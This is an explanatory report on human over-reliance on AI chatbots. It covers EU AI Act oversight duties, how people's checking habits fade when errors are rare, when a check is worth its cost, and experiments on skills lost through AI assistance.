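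It would be hard to prove that either had failed. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show that an overseer lacked it. Often nobody can even establish that the decision was bad. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by a common rule of thumb that requires at least 80%. But one more woman invited would have made the rates equal, and an overseer who saw no problem might not have been relying too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at evidence such as how quickly an overseer approved each decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise gives human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance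 tests can't easily cover.

Official technical standards could set out what companies should do, but the standards bodies are still working on most of them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard for the Act, on quality management.

Companies might also comply in a harmful way. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a system's maker could protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt everything the system produces. An overseer might then reject an applicant whom the system had rightly recommended. The Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms, perhaps because lawmakers preferred mistakes that leave people in control.

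Neither article helps the tenant much. She isn't at work when she asks about her deposit, and a general-purpose chatbot that answers her is probably not a high-risk system. Unless the chatbot's maker has chosen to add a reminder to check its answers, she will have to think of checking herself.

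## Does the skill last as AI improves and its errors become rarer?

Nobody knows whether people who have learned to watch for over-reliance still do so months later, because researchers have usually tested them on the same day. The habit could easily weaken as AI improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. People who hand over more of their work may also lose the knowledge they need to check it. But some weakening would be reasonable, since a more reliable system needs less checking.

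### What happens when errors are rare

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of a user's questions wrong. The chance that 50 answers are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. So if many people took a course on over-reliance and then asked 50 questions each, more than a third of them would have no error to catch. Most of the others would get only one or two errors, and might not notice them.

A formula from Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, suggests how this experience could wear down a warning. It treats what people have been told about an AI's reliability as if it were a number of answers they had already seen:

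perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + right answers seen) ÷ (k + all answers seen)

Here k is the weight a person gives the statement, measured in answers she has seen herself. Suppose a teacher says that a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If a student gives this as much weight as 10 answers she has seen herself, then after 50 right answers she will estimate the chatbot's reliability at (8 + 50) ÷ 60, or about 97%. If she gives the statement the weight of 30 answers, her estimate will be 92.5%.

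If the chatbot is really right 98% of the time, both figures are closer to the truth than what the teacher said, so the student should let that part of the lesson fade. But the formula assumes she finds out whether each answer was right, and chatbot users often don't find out. Trattner has explored the formula in simulations but has not yet tested his theory on people.

Psychologists have found a similar problem in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in bags. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Even so, people would miss only about a twelfth as many targets in the same number of bags, because there would be a fiftieth as many to find. Rarer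 chatbot errors should likewise do less harm in total, even if people catch a smaller share of them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that there was no target. In the terms of the worked example, their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations. Their discrimination, the ability to tell targets from other objects, did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high.

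People may be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of error. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the result is a reason to worry about chatbots, because even if 2% of answers are wrong, a particular error, such as a wrong medicine dose, may be far rarer.

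### Retraining with frequent targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned after each search whether they were right. The bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

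Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study in which Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the final one. Screeners did better when the objects were common, and some of the improvement carried over to the final set. One later set can't show whether the improvement would last a month at a real checkpoint.

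In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. Extra displays with feedback helped them find more of these letters, whether the displays came bunched together or scattered through the task. In one experiment, they found 75.6% of the rare letters with the extra displays and 68.0% without them. False alarms did not reliably rise.

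But the benefit was narrow, as in the Berlin experiments. When students searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one letter, they got no better at finding the other.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. This complicates training with planted AI errors, because an honest teacher would tell people afterwards how rare real errors are, which might undo some of the benefit.

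In many countries, airport screening software projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener when he has spotted one. Becker and colleagues write that airports use this mainly to train and monitor screeners, but that it may also help them find real threats. But in medicine, the breast-screening study found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so test cases might still help someone who works alone, as most chatbot users do.

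Constant feedback could even make people less watchful. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "no target" when they got feedback after every search, probably because the feedback kept showing them how rare targets were. A chatbot user who checks every answer will mostly find that the chatbot was right, so she may soon stop checking.

Practice may also help less with chatbot errors than with letters, because many false answers have no visible flaw.

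### When is a check worth the time?

A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error causes an hour of extra work. The check then saves time on average only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time, because 10% × 50% × 60 minutes is three minutes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the check saves time only if an uncaught error causes more than five hours of extra work. The table shows how this threshold changes with the error rate and the quality of the check.

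| AI's error rate | Loss that justifies a 3-minute check catching 50% of errors | Loss that justifies one catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 1 hour | over 33 minutes |
| 2% | over 5 hours | over 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 0.5% | over 20 hours | over 11 hours |

A trained person who checks fewer answers as AI improves may be doing the right thing. Researchers who only counted how many answers people checked a year after a course could mistake good judgement for a loss of skill.

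Some answers are still worth checking even when errors are very rare. Suppose missing a trip is as bad for a traveller as losing 40 hours, and three minutes on a consulate's website would catch 90% of wrong visa answers. The check is then worth the time as long as the chatbot gets more than about one visa question in 700 wrong.

As AI improves, people should learn to respond to a warning sign, such as a missing source, by checking the answer rather than rejecting it. Suppose wrong answers lack a source ten times as often as right ones. If 20% of all answers are wrong, an answer without a source has a 71% chance of being wrong, and the user might reasonably reject it. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 17%. Rejecting the answer would then usually be a mistake, but checking it would still be worthwhile in the example with the one-hour loss, where the threshold was 10%.

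The calculation leaves out the harm a bad check can do. A user who checks answers by thinking them over might catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 5% of the right ones. If 2 answers in 100 are wrong, she would catch one error and reject about five right answers. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, she would do better not to check this way, even if it took no time. Looking up a visa rule is much less likely to lead her to reject a right answer.

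People also rarely know how often a chatbot is wrong about the kind of question they are asking. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time on average may be wrong far more often about obscure topics or recent changes in the law. A user doesn't need exact figures, but she should be able to recognise when an error would have serious consequences, when the chatbot is likely to be wrong and when a reliable check is easy. Being suspicious of every answer would waste her time, and she would probably not keep it up.

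### Losing the ability to check

The calculation also leaves out the practice people get from checking. If they stop doing a task themselves, they may catch fewer errors when they do check. If their chance of catching an error falls from 50% to 25%, each check is half as useful.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could ask it for the answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Other participants did all 15 problems without AI. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading questions. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

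| On the last three problems, without AI | Had used AI | Had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1: solved | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, experiment 1: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Fractions, experiment 2: skipped | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading, experiment 3: solved | 76% | 89% |
| Reading, experiment 3: skipped | 8% | 1% |

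The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had scored similarly on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

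These results may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill, because people without AI had just worked through more problems by themselves. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might disappear within hours. GPT-5's answers were right, so copying them was not over-reliance. The risk is that people who have missed this practice won't recognise a wrong answer later.

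Other experiments have found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a workplace problem answered questions about it afterwards without AI. They did no worse than people who had no AI at any stage, and less educated participants did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But they answered straight away and didn't have to solve a new problem, so they may have remembered the content without gaining any skill.

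*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes similarly mixed evidence from other tasks. After some hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. In a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues, people performed better with AI and were no worse after losing it.

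### Four weeks of talking to an AI about fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on whether people learn to judge claims by discussing them with an AI. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without AI.

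The discussions raised accuracy on the same items by about 21 percentage points, but participants didn't become better at judging new ones. In week 4, their accuracy on new items after the discussion was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, though that drop could easily be due to chance.

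The experiment gives little reason to think that such chats build lasting skill, but it is also weak evidence that they destroy it. Trattner points out that no comparison group went four weeks without AI. Participants may have done worse because they became bored or because the later items were harder. Each session had only four new items, so the 15.3-point drop amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person.

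The experiment doesn't show that lessons in checking would fail, because the chatbot was meant to correct beliefs, not to teach people how to check. In a mathematics experiment that Trattner cites, unrestricted help from a chatbot made pupils do worse on a later exam taken without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this.

In an experiment in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), medical trainees repeated an AI's errors when they later made decisions alone, as the Deusto participants had. But they were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case the AI had got right.

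Routine use might also weaken the habit of reflection. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. Students who trusted and routinely used AI, including those with more experience of it, reported less reflection, less need to understand their coursework and less critical thinking.

A survey like this can't show whether AI use made students less reflective or less reflective students used AI more. Students also rated their own thinking, which they may misjudge. The survey is a reason to follow students over several years, but it doesn't establish that their habits changed.

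### How long did researchers follow people after training?

The table shows when researchers last tested people in several of the experiments on over-reliance, and what was different about the test.

| Training | Last test | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT for Estonian pupils | Same session | Pupils had practised nothing beforehand |
| Warnings in the Deusto experiments | Same session | The AI was switched off |
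| Early wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiment | Up to about two hours later | Another fault, with the same aid |
| Feedback on an AI's confidence scores | Same session | Nothing: same AI and same task |
| Debugging advice on hotel reviews | Same session | Other reviews, with the same AI |
| Game about training a language model | Same session | A conversation with a persuasive chatbot |
| Workshop for French pupils | Two days later | Science problems the workshop had not covered |

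The workshop and the game provide some evidence that training carries over to a new task, at least for a short time. But none of these experiments, and seemingly no other trial, trained people on one AI system and then tested whether they relied appropriately on another. Nor does any trial seem to have tested whether the benefits of such training last for months. This is a serious gap, because a chatbot's maker may replace the model within months of a course. A pupil who has learned to look for arithmetic mistakes may find none in the new model's answers and miss the errors it does make.

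Other kinds of training give some reason for hope. The debiasing game still had an effect after eight weeks. Trattner writes that the benefits of training against misinformation have faded within weeks or months where researchers measured them. But rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or by a podcast, still helped people a year later. A rule such as "ask whether the treatment was compared with anything" may last because it applies to many claims, whoever makes them.

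Remembering a rule isn't enough, though, because people seldom realise without prompting that a new case calls for it, as Trattner notes.

Trattner recommends testing people after a delay, on new claims and without AI. That would show whether they can still judge claims on their own. Researchers would also have to give them an AI that makes mistakes to see whether they still avoid over-relying on it. For example, researchers could randomly assign some people to a course on when to check AI answers, wait three months, and then have everyone use a chatbot they hadn't used before. They would record whether trained people checked more when a mistake would have serious consequences, how many errors they caught and how many right answers they rejected. They could also ask people to mark the answers they had accepted without good reason.

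Such a trial would need many participants. At a 2% error rate, 100 people who asked 50 questions each would see only about 100 errors in total. Researchers could plant more errors, but participants who noticed one would probably become more careful, as some of the Berlin students did. How participants handled the first error would then be the best evidence of what they had retained.
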